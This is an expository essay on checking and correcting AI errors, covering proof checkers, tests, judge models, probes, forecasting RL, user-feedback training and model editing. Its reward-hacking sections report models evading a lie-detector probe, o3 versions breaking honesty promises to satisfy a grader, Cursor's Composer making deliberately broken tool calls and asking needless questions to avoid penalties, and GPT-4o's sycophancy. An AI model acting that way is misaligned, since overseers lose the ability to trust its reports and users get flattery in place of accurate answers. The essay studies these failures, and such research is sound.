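Lean confirms that an argument proves the claim in the file, but not that this claim is the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Someone could define "Riemann hypothesis" as 1 = 1, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have written that statement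 to suit the proof.

A Lean proof can also rest on an extra assumption that its writer has declared as an axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result in a separate check, in which an independently written kernel checked nearly 1.5 million declarations and found no errors. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the checks are not circular, because the checking programs produced the verdicts and anyone can rerun the scripts that Rubinstein published.

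The kernel itself could have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at looking for them. Some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

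These checks do not cover what people or models write about the proof in ordinary language. Alpöge's summary of the parts that Claude worked out drew on a machine-written account, and Alpöge warned that it "might make zero sense". Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still did not prove the main inequality. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. A model could therefore give a confident but mistaken explanation of a correct theorem, and Lean would not detect the mistake. Lean also cannot check facts that do not follow from axioms, such as Kalai's birthday.

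### Program tests and corrective gain

Tests that someone else wrote are as independent of the model as a proof checker is, but they try only some of the possible inputs. In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by about 80 times, and GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. So about one in seven of the programs that passed the original tests was wrong, and those tests had missed about half of all the wrong programs. A model that writes its own tests can repeat the same misunderstanding in the program and the tests.

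A correct verdict also has to change the next draft in the right direction. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on small models that call tools, for example to look up a contact. A model makes a call, the call fails, and a program adds both the call and the error message to the prompt. The *corrective gain* measures how this changes the chance of the same call:

corrective gain = ln(probability of the call before the attempt) − ln(probability of the call after the failure)

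The gain is positive if the failure made the model less likely to repeat the call. It was negative in all six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. It averaged −17.4, or about −1 per token, so each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as probable. Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, including the correct one, and found that the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54% after the failure.

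The models were mostly copying. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without giving its result, 83% of the effect remained. A longer error message that named the right argument made almost no difference.

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks on its own, with different ways of handling a failed call:

| After a failed call, the program | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
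|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error in the prompt | 42% | 31% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
| Keeps the call but blocks the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the attempt worked worst because the model always chose the most probable token, so the same prompt produced the same call. Blocking the call nearly ended the repetition but did not help the model solve more tasks. The instruction raised the number of tasks solved, but its effect on repetition was within the margin of error.

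Larger models in the same family showed a weaker effect. If the trend continued, the effect would vanish between 20 and 79 billion parameters, but Gumaan advises against relying on that estimate. These results are a reason to measure how a failure message affects the next draft, but they provide little evidence about frontier models.

### A second model as the verifier

Essays and informal proofs have no test to run, so developers often ask another model to judge them. The judge may share the first model's mistakes, since most large models learn from much the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed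 only a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them.

Judges can also report errors that do not exist. DeepSeek found this problem in 2025 while training DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Its verifier learned to predict the scores that human experts gave to proofs, but it could correctly predict a low score and still cite a fault that did not exist. DeepSeek added another verifier to check whether the faults were real. It also had the proof-writing model grade its own work and rewarded it for grading accurately, so that admitting a gap earned a higher reward than claiming a flawed proof was complete. With a lot of computation at answer time, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates.

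### Agreement between samples

Another option is to ask one model the same question several times, since invented answers often vary. Simply counting different wordings would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, compares meanings instead. The model answers perhaps ten times, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of the probability in group k, then

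semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai form three equal groups, so their entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. Ten versions of "Paris" form one group, so their entropy is zero.

A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, averaged over several models and datasets. For entropy over the wordings, the figure was 69%.

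Semantic entropy fails to detect mistakes that a model makes consistently. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 98% of the time and "Canberra" 2% of the time. Its semantic entropy is 0.10. On another question, it gives the right answer 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time, for an entropy of 1.23. A system that rejects high-entropy answers would accept "Sydney" and reject the right answer to the other question. Farquhar and colleagues recognised this limit and claimed only to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

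Comparing a model's answers with each other misses errors that the model makes consistently. When Kalai and colleagues had four models abstain if two of their own answers disagreed, about a third of the errors remained in three of the models and two-thirds in the fourth. Majority voting among a model's answers has the same weakness.

### A model's review of its own answer

The least independent verifier of a model's answer is the same model with that answer still in its prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) by asking a model to answer a question, look for problems in its answer, and answer again, with no outside information about whether the first answer was right.

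| Model and test | First answer right | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Every score fell when the model reviewed its own answers. Some earlier studies that reported gains had used the reference answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's mathematics score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The sharp drop on common-sense questions may be due in large part to the prompt, since telling a model to find problems with an answer encourages it to abandon a good one.

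Training can improve a model's ability to correct its own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt each mathematics problem twice. The reward included a bonus for turning a wrong first attempt into a right second one. Without such a bonus, the model tends to learn to give its best answer first and then not change it. Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The model had no outside evidence while answering, but the training reward depended on known answers.

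In 2025, DeepSeek reported that a model can learn to recheck its work without being rewarded specifically for doing so. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and the right format. The model's reasoning grew longer, and it began rechecking earlier steps. Its first-try accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, although DeepSeek did not measure how much of the gain came from rechecking.

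Models may also fail to correct errors that they are able to correct. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical mistakes either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, 14 models not trained for long reasoning failed to correct nearly two-thirds of the mistakes in their own replies that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference.

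Models can lose track of which text they wrote in a long conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, 2026) had six open models complete some word pairs and copy others. When later asked which words were which, without feedback, the models were right about 76% of the words they had copied but only 38% of those they had produced. Telling them after each response whether it was right brought both figures to about 57%, not far above chance, and in some models confidence stopped tracking accuracy. Ranjan and colleagues warn that a model with this problem could treat its own mistake as a fact from the user. Because the experiment used arbitrary words, it does not show how often this happens with real claims.

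### Probes that read internal activity

A probe judges whether an answer is true from a model's internal activity instead of its words. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained one on the activity of models processing true and false statements, and it identified which statements were true 71–83% of the time, depending on the model. Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that probes of this kind could fail on statements containing "not". Such a probe has evidently learned something that correlates with truth in its training examples but not always elsewhere.

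Probes could still catch some errors that sampling misses. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues found cases in which a model's internal activity pointed to the right answer while the model kept writing a wrong one. Their probes often worked poorly on new kinds of questions. A probe is also unlikely to help when a model has thoroughly learned a falsehood, because the model's internal activity may then look much as it does for a fact.

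Recognising an unfamiliar name is an easier task. In 2024, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found patterns in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguished familiar athletes, films, songs and cities from unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" pattern made a model decline questions it could have answered, and strengthening the "familiar" one made it invent facts, as in Anthropic's experiment with Michael Batkin. A probe for these patterns can flag an answer as a guess before the model starts writing it, but it misses wrong answers about familiar names.

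Probes are attractive as a source of reward because they take much less computation than searching for evidence. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used them to train Gemma 3 12B to correct or withdraw doubtful claims. Goodfire reports a 58% reduction in hallucinations when the probes also ran while the model answered.

The model may learn to evade the probe. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a probe to decide which answers to penalize as lies during training. Under some conditions, RL produced models that gave deceptive answers over 85% of the time without triggering the probe. Training produced honest models when the probe initially caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Developers can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the model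 as it reads the answer. The trained model then can't hide an error by changing the activations that the probe reads, but it can still learn to use wording that the probe misjudges.

### Training against a fallible checker

RL can train a model to give wrong answers that its checker accepts. Take again the model that is right 10% of the time and the checker that passes 5% of its wrong answers. At first, 14.5% of the model's answers pass. Suppose training makes all passing answers more likely by the same factor until the model gives no others. The pass rate reaches 100%, but 31% of the answers are still wrong. The checker rejected 95% of the errors before training but now rejects none, because the only errors left are those it accepts.

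The outcome is worse if the model learns what the checker looks for, because it can then produce new errors that pass the check. Wen and colleagues found the same problem with human raters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether RL teaches models to follow the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. Ordinary tests can't easily show this, because when the grader rewards helpful answers, a model aiming to please the grader behaves just like one aiming to help.

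The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in an RL run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

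| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about completion hardly changed its behaviour. The documents saying that the grader rewards honesty, however, made it keep most of its promises. Both sets of documents made the early version break the promise less often, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

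Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 percentage points to 86.

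None of these experiments measured factual errors, and the o3 versions were not the released model. The same tendency could still produce confident errors. If a model has learned that its grader accepts a popular mistake, it can get rewarded for repeating it, even if the model's internal activity distinguishes the mistake from the truth. Adding more training tasks may not remove the tendency, because a model that predicts its graders well will get high rewards on those tasks too.

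Reading the model's written reasoning helps only in part, because a model can follow the grader without mentioning it. The o3 versions mentioned a grader in 30–32% of their responses on tasks designed to reveal this behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Asking a model directly is even less reliable. When the researchers put the conflict in the prompt, some models recognised it as a test and sided with the users because they expected that to score well.

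## Learning from real outcomes and from users

Some researchers train models to forecast real events and base the reward on the outcomes, because a model can learn which mistakes a grader accepts but can't influence an outcome such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas. Companies also train models on users' reactions. These are far more plentiful than resolved forecasts, but they show what people liked or accepted, which isn't always what was true.

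### Rewarding forecasts after the event

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date when the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned about the question and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score.

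All the events were already over, so training didn't have to wait for them, but the researchers had to keep the outcomes from the model. They took three main precautions with their 1,265 test questions:

1. Every test forecast had a date after the last training question had resolved.
2. They used only questions that were originally due to close before they built the test set. Suppose a market asks whether a minister will resign by December. If researchers collect resolved questions in June, this one appears only if the minister has already resigned, so its presence gives away the answer.
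3. OpenAI's o3 checked the headlines for anything that nobody could have known on the forecast date, and the researchers dropped the questions it flagged.

They also showed the model each training question only once, because it could remember the outcome on a second pass. The best version trained on about 100,000 additional questions, most of them machine-written, and combined seven forecasts for each test question.

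| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 9 points |
| The model after training | 0.190 | 6 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 9 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 4 |

The trained model beat o1, which was probably much larger, but did not beat the market. It still made $52 on stakes of $433 in a simulation that bet one share on every test question. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit if it is right often enough when it disagrees with the price. Nearly all of the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%.

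The first training runs produced a new kind of confident error. With the standard version of GRPO, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers stopped dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, the 39% fell to 8%.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make training favour overconfident forecasts. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half of the model's sampled forecasts are 90% and half are 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.19. The 90% forecast scores better on average, since 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. But after the division, the better forecast gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1, whatever the size of the difference. Training then favours the 100% forecast nine times out of ten and disfavours it by the same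 amount once.

### Later results and leaked answers

Later projects found similar gains with other models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 events that took place after its original training data ended, rewarding its forecasts with the logarithmic score. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell from 22 points to 10. A model seven times larger, without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211 and a calibration error of 19 points.

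In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score, possibly because the Brier penalty has an upper limit. The logarithmic penalty has no limit, so one unlikely event can dominate an update. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues had limited this penalty by keeping forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. After Mantic's training on about 10,000 questions, the open model gpt-oss-120b forecast slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro.

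In these projects the researchers gathered the news beforehand, so training could not improve how the model searched for it. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model search the web during training. One filter blocked prediction-market sites, another removed pages and lines dated after the forecast, and a second model judged the rest. Calibration error fell from 19 points to 13. The trained model's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but both would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The market's prices scored 0.189.

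Filtering search results by date alone doesn't keep out information about the outcome. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded search results while questions were still open, then repeated some of the searches with date filters after the outcomes were known. Filtered results from the search service Exa made the outcome almost explicit for 92% of the questions. With those results, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080, compared with 0.224 when it used results recorded from another service while the questions were open. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues took their headlines from Exa, so they were wise to add the check with o3.

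On the recorded evidence, the five models in *ForecastGym* scored between 0.208 and 0.244, and the market scored 0.176. Events that Claude Sonnet 5 gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. None of the models made a significant profit in simulated trading with fees. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Where models fell far behind the market, Tao, Li and Fan attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never saw as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000. The market gave a 99% chance of sales above 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. Rewarding calibration can teach a model to be less sure in such a case, but it can't supply the missing sales data.

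### Why outcomes are slow and scarce

A model trained on its own live forecasts can't learn from a forecast until the outcome is known. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept this delay to about a day. At 8 p.m. each day, the system gave a model about 500 questions that were due to resolve the next day. At 8:30 the next evening, it looked up the outcomes, calculated the rewards and updated the weights. Three small open models became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days. But the researchers discarded about 36% of the questions because the system couldn't retrieve their outcomes in time. A daily cycle also excludes most questions about elections, lawsuits or drug trials, which can take months or years to settle.

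Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events, but only events that happened after the model's training data ended are useful. A newer model's training data may include the outcomes of those events, so developers have to keep collecting new ones. Machine-written questions can add to the supply, although *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on such questions lowered performance until the researchers selected them carefully.

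Each outcome also carries little information. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two forecasts put it at 70% and 80%. If the event happens, as it usually will, the less accurate forecast gets the better Brier score. Over many such events, the accurate forecast's score is better by 0.01 on average, but the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 events. A mathematics problem with a known answer doesn't have this noise.

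An alternative is to reward a model for matching the market price, which is available immediately. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes such experiments. The news summary given to the model contained the price or a close figure in 0.8% of cases, so leaks are a problem here too. The method also loses the main advantage of training on outcomes, because the model learns the traders' mistakes along with their knowledge.

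Most errors users meet are not forecasting errors, and no prediction market will resolve a question such as when Kalai's birthday is. Training on forecasts might still help with such questions if it teaches a more general caution. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* provides some evidence that it does, reporting that RL on questions drawn from daily news also reduced an eight-billion-parameter model's hallucinations on SimpleQA.

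### Betting with an invented currency

Several of these projects used market questions but gave the models no money to bet. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, a small preregistered pilot, Todasco (2025) gave models an invented currency. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others predicted which answers would be right. In one condition, the predictors answered only yes or no. In the other, they started with 1,000,000 "LLMCoin" and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. The questions came in four rounds, with the results of each round added to the prompt before the next.

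| Stake | Bets | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Overall accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .089). Between the first and last rounds, accuracy rose by 12 points with betting and by 3 points without it, a significant difference. However, the betting runs started 4 points lower, so part of their larger gain made up that gap.

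The stakes were informative, but the largest ones did so well partly for less interesting reasons. Four of the six answering models were right at least 90% of the time, so a predictor could bet heavily on them without judging the question. The predictors' balances also grew from 1 million to an average of 4.3 million before the final round, which let them place more large bets late in the game, when they were more accurate anyway.

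It is also unclear what probability a given stake stands for. At even odds, a stake of s on a prediction with a chance p of being right has an expected gain of

s(2p − 1)

For any p above 50%, this increases with s. To maximize its expected balance, a model would bet the maximum on its most confident predictions until its budget ran short, and the minimum on the rest. The predictors instead spread their stakes over the whole range, as a cautious human gambler might.

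Nobody could spend LLMCoin, so a stake is best understood as stated confidence in another unit. The pilot doesn't show that this unit is better than a percentage, because predictors in the other condition weren't asked for their confidence. The only consequence of a losing bet within the game was a smaller budget for the next round, and no predictor had a net loss in any round, so the pilot hardly tested the effect of losing. The models' weights never changed, and a new conversation would start without the lessons or the winnings. If developers used the winnings as a reward in training, the stakes would affect later answers, and the betting rule would matter as much as any other scoring rule.

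### Accepted suggestions and frequent retraining

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it on whether people accept the suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. With a chance p of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is

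0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. This is the abstention threshold again, with users in place of an answer key. The company could release a new version and collect the data for the next one within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

By March 2026, Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report testing and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

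Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The company had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never counted against it. Later it began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were no doubt useful, but the reward gave the model no incentive to stop asking, and the number of edits fell sharply until the company changed the reward.

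User feedback is least likely to catch the errors that users believe. Someone who asks a chatbot for a person's birthday may have no way to check the reply. If it is wrong but convincing, the user has no reason to complain and may even give it a thumbs-up. Feedback on code is more reliable, because a programmer who keeps an edit has often run it.

### When approval became a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama partly on heart reactions, which people gave to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. They trained a reward model to predict the hearts and combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users gave 10% more hearts when the weight on hearts was small and 28% more when it was three times as large, but the larger weight reduced the helpfulness score further. The model's tone also became more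 cheerful. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to end messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts whatever the message contains.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so the company went ahead.

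OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account gives accuracy figures, so the effect on factual answers is unknown. But a model that agrees with whatever users think will also agree with their false beliefs, and the ratings that rewarded this agreement came from the same people who held those beliefs.

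Users' written replies contain more information than a thumb or a heart. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on these replies without any ratings. For each token in an answer, they compared the probability the model gave it originally with the probability it gave after reading what the user wrote next:

advantage = ln(probability after reading the reply ÷ probability before)

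If a user objects to a birthday the model gave, and the objection lowers the probability of "July" from 0.2 to 0.05, the advantage is ln 0.25, or −1.39, and training makes "July" less likely in future. After training on 14,000 real conversations, all four models became better at following instructions, but their scores on a knowledge exam changed by less than one point. The method also depends on the user being right. If a mistaken objection lowers the probability of a correct answer, training will make that answer less likely in future.

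### Does correction require something to lose?

People sometimes argue that models can't be corrected the way traders are. They reason that correction requires whoever made the error to bear a loss, and that users and companies bear the losses from a model's errors while the model bears none.

The first premise is false as stated, because learners can correct confident errors without having anything to lose. The students in Metcalfe and Eich's experiments lost nothing, yet they corrected their most confident errors. Kelly bettors can lose nearly all their money without changing their minds. Training on outcomes halved Qwen3-32B's calibration error, although the model forfeited nothing. The weight updates made overconfident forecasts less likely. The prospect of a loss also encourages a trader to be cautious beforehand, but training can produce something similar. Composer began asking questions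 before risky edits, although it had no money or job at stake.

This reply also makes the second premise less important, because a weight update works the same way whether or not the model has interests that a penalty could harm. Such updates don't always work well. RL can't reinforce an honest answer that the model never gives, and a model may learn to avoid the penalty instead of the error, as Composer's broken tool calls show.

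A trader who loses a bet today has less money to bet tomorrow, but a released model's weights normally stay fixed after it makes an error. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that any improvement after a user's correction disappears once the correction is no longer in the prompt. Penalties during training don't help with an error that nobody discovers until after release.

However, developers choose to keep weights fixed, and Cursor's releases show that a company can shorten the delay to a few hours. It is harder to speed up how soon someone notices that a believable answer was false. The argument is therefore wrong about what models can learn, but it describes fairly well what happens to most released models between versions.

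### What companies lose

The third premise is partly true, and it matters because companies decide what to train and release. If they lose money or customers because of their models' errors, they have a reason to correct them. Courts have not always made these companies pay. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, while OpenAI paid nothing.

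In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website's chatbot had given wrong information about a refund for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was, in effect, responsible for its own actions. The conversation took place in 2022, and the chatbot may not have been a language model, but the ruling made the company pay for an error by a chatbot it could correct or remove.

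A court in Georgia reached a different result in May 2025. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warns users about errors and because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. If a warning is enough to avoid paying damages, a company can reduce its losses without making its model more accurate.

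Commercial pressure can also work against accuracy. Han, Chen and colleagues found that new users who gave more heart reactions were more likely to still be using Meta's chatbot a week or two later. A company that loses customers when its model disappoints them has a reason to make the model agreeable as well as correct.

Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had mostly used its hallucination tests to track progress, and the results had not directly blocked a launch. In response to the episode, it committed to treating hallucination, deception and similar problems as reasons to withhold a model, even when users in trials like it. This could prevent many confident errors at once, but it is an imprecise way to correct any particular one. To remove the sycophancy, OpenAI had to restore the whole previous version, which meant losing the update's more recent data and intended improvements to memory.

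## Editing a single wrong fact in a trained model

*Model editing* changes one fact in a model's weights and tries to leave everything else alone. It is a much narrower correction than withdrawing a whole update, as OpenAI did to remove the sycophancy from GPT-4o. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, reinforcement learning has no better answer to reinforce, but an editor can supply the right one directly. However, the editor must already have found the error and know the right answer, because the method doesn't help with either.

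### Finding where a model stores a fact

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers, called a *state*, and every layer adds to that state. In each layer, *attention* copies information from earlier tokens, and the *feed-forward* part works on each token separately.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the internal states that matter most when GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. They ran it on 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", stopping before the last word. Adding random noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then kept the noise but restored one state at a time. Restoring a middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered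 8.7 points. The feed-forward parts contributed much more to this recovery than attention did.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) concludes that the feed-forward parts of a model's middle layers work like a lookup table. The name of a fact's subject produces a *key*, k, and a weight matrix, W, turns it into a *value*, Wk, which encodes what the model recalls about the subject.

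### Writing a new value

Their editing method is called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it takes three steps:

1. Find the key, k\*, by averaging the layer's activity over short random texts that end in "Space Needle".
2. Find a value, v\*, that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output. This step minimises −ln of the probability of "Paris", plus a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
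3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*.

Many changes to W would achieve the last step. ROME uses the one that disturbs the values of other keys least, measured by squared error:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C records which directions the layer's keys usually point in, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new W by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key, k, the output moves by the same vector, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by

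(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Suppose keys have only two numbers, one for landmarks in general and one for the Space Needle in particular. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1) and another landmark's is (1, 0). If C were the same in every direction, the other landmark would receive half of the change. But many subjects have keys with a landmark component, so suppose C is 4 in that direction and 1 in the other. The other landmark then receives only 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or a fifth, of the change.

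ROME writes one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, writes many at once and spreads the change over several layers. A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts each change to directions that should not affect knowledge the editor wants to keep.

### The usual tests

Researchers usually test whether an edit works for the original wording, whether it still works when the prompt is reworded, and whether it leaves other facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues tested edits using thousands of deliberately false facts, so that a model could not pass because it had already learned the answer. In the first two columns below, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The last column covers similar subjects, for which the old answer should remain more probable.

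| Method, on GPT-2 XL | Original wording | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

Ordinary fine-tuning damaged facts about similar subjects, and limiting the fine-tuning made the edit fail on reworded prompts. ROME did well on all three tests. However, in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues found that an edit may have extensive side effects when its subject has many known relations or the model has learned the subject very firmly.

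### When the model answers freely

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that models had answered wrongly, made one edit at a time to correct the answers, and asked the questions again. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

The usual test was easier in four ways. It repeated the exact prompt used for the edit, gave credit for partly correct answers, and cut off the response at the length of the right answer. It also supplied the correct earlier tokens while checking later ones. If the answer was "Horacio Coppola", the model saw "Horacio" before it had to produce "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name.

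Cutting answers off at the correct length hid many failures. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, 78% of answers were right when the test cut them off, but only 56% were right when the model ended them itself. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" and then added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the right name over and over, which is a less serious fault than giving the wrong name.

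### Old answers and missing consequences

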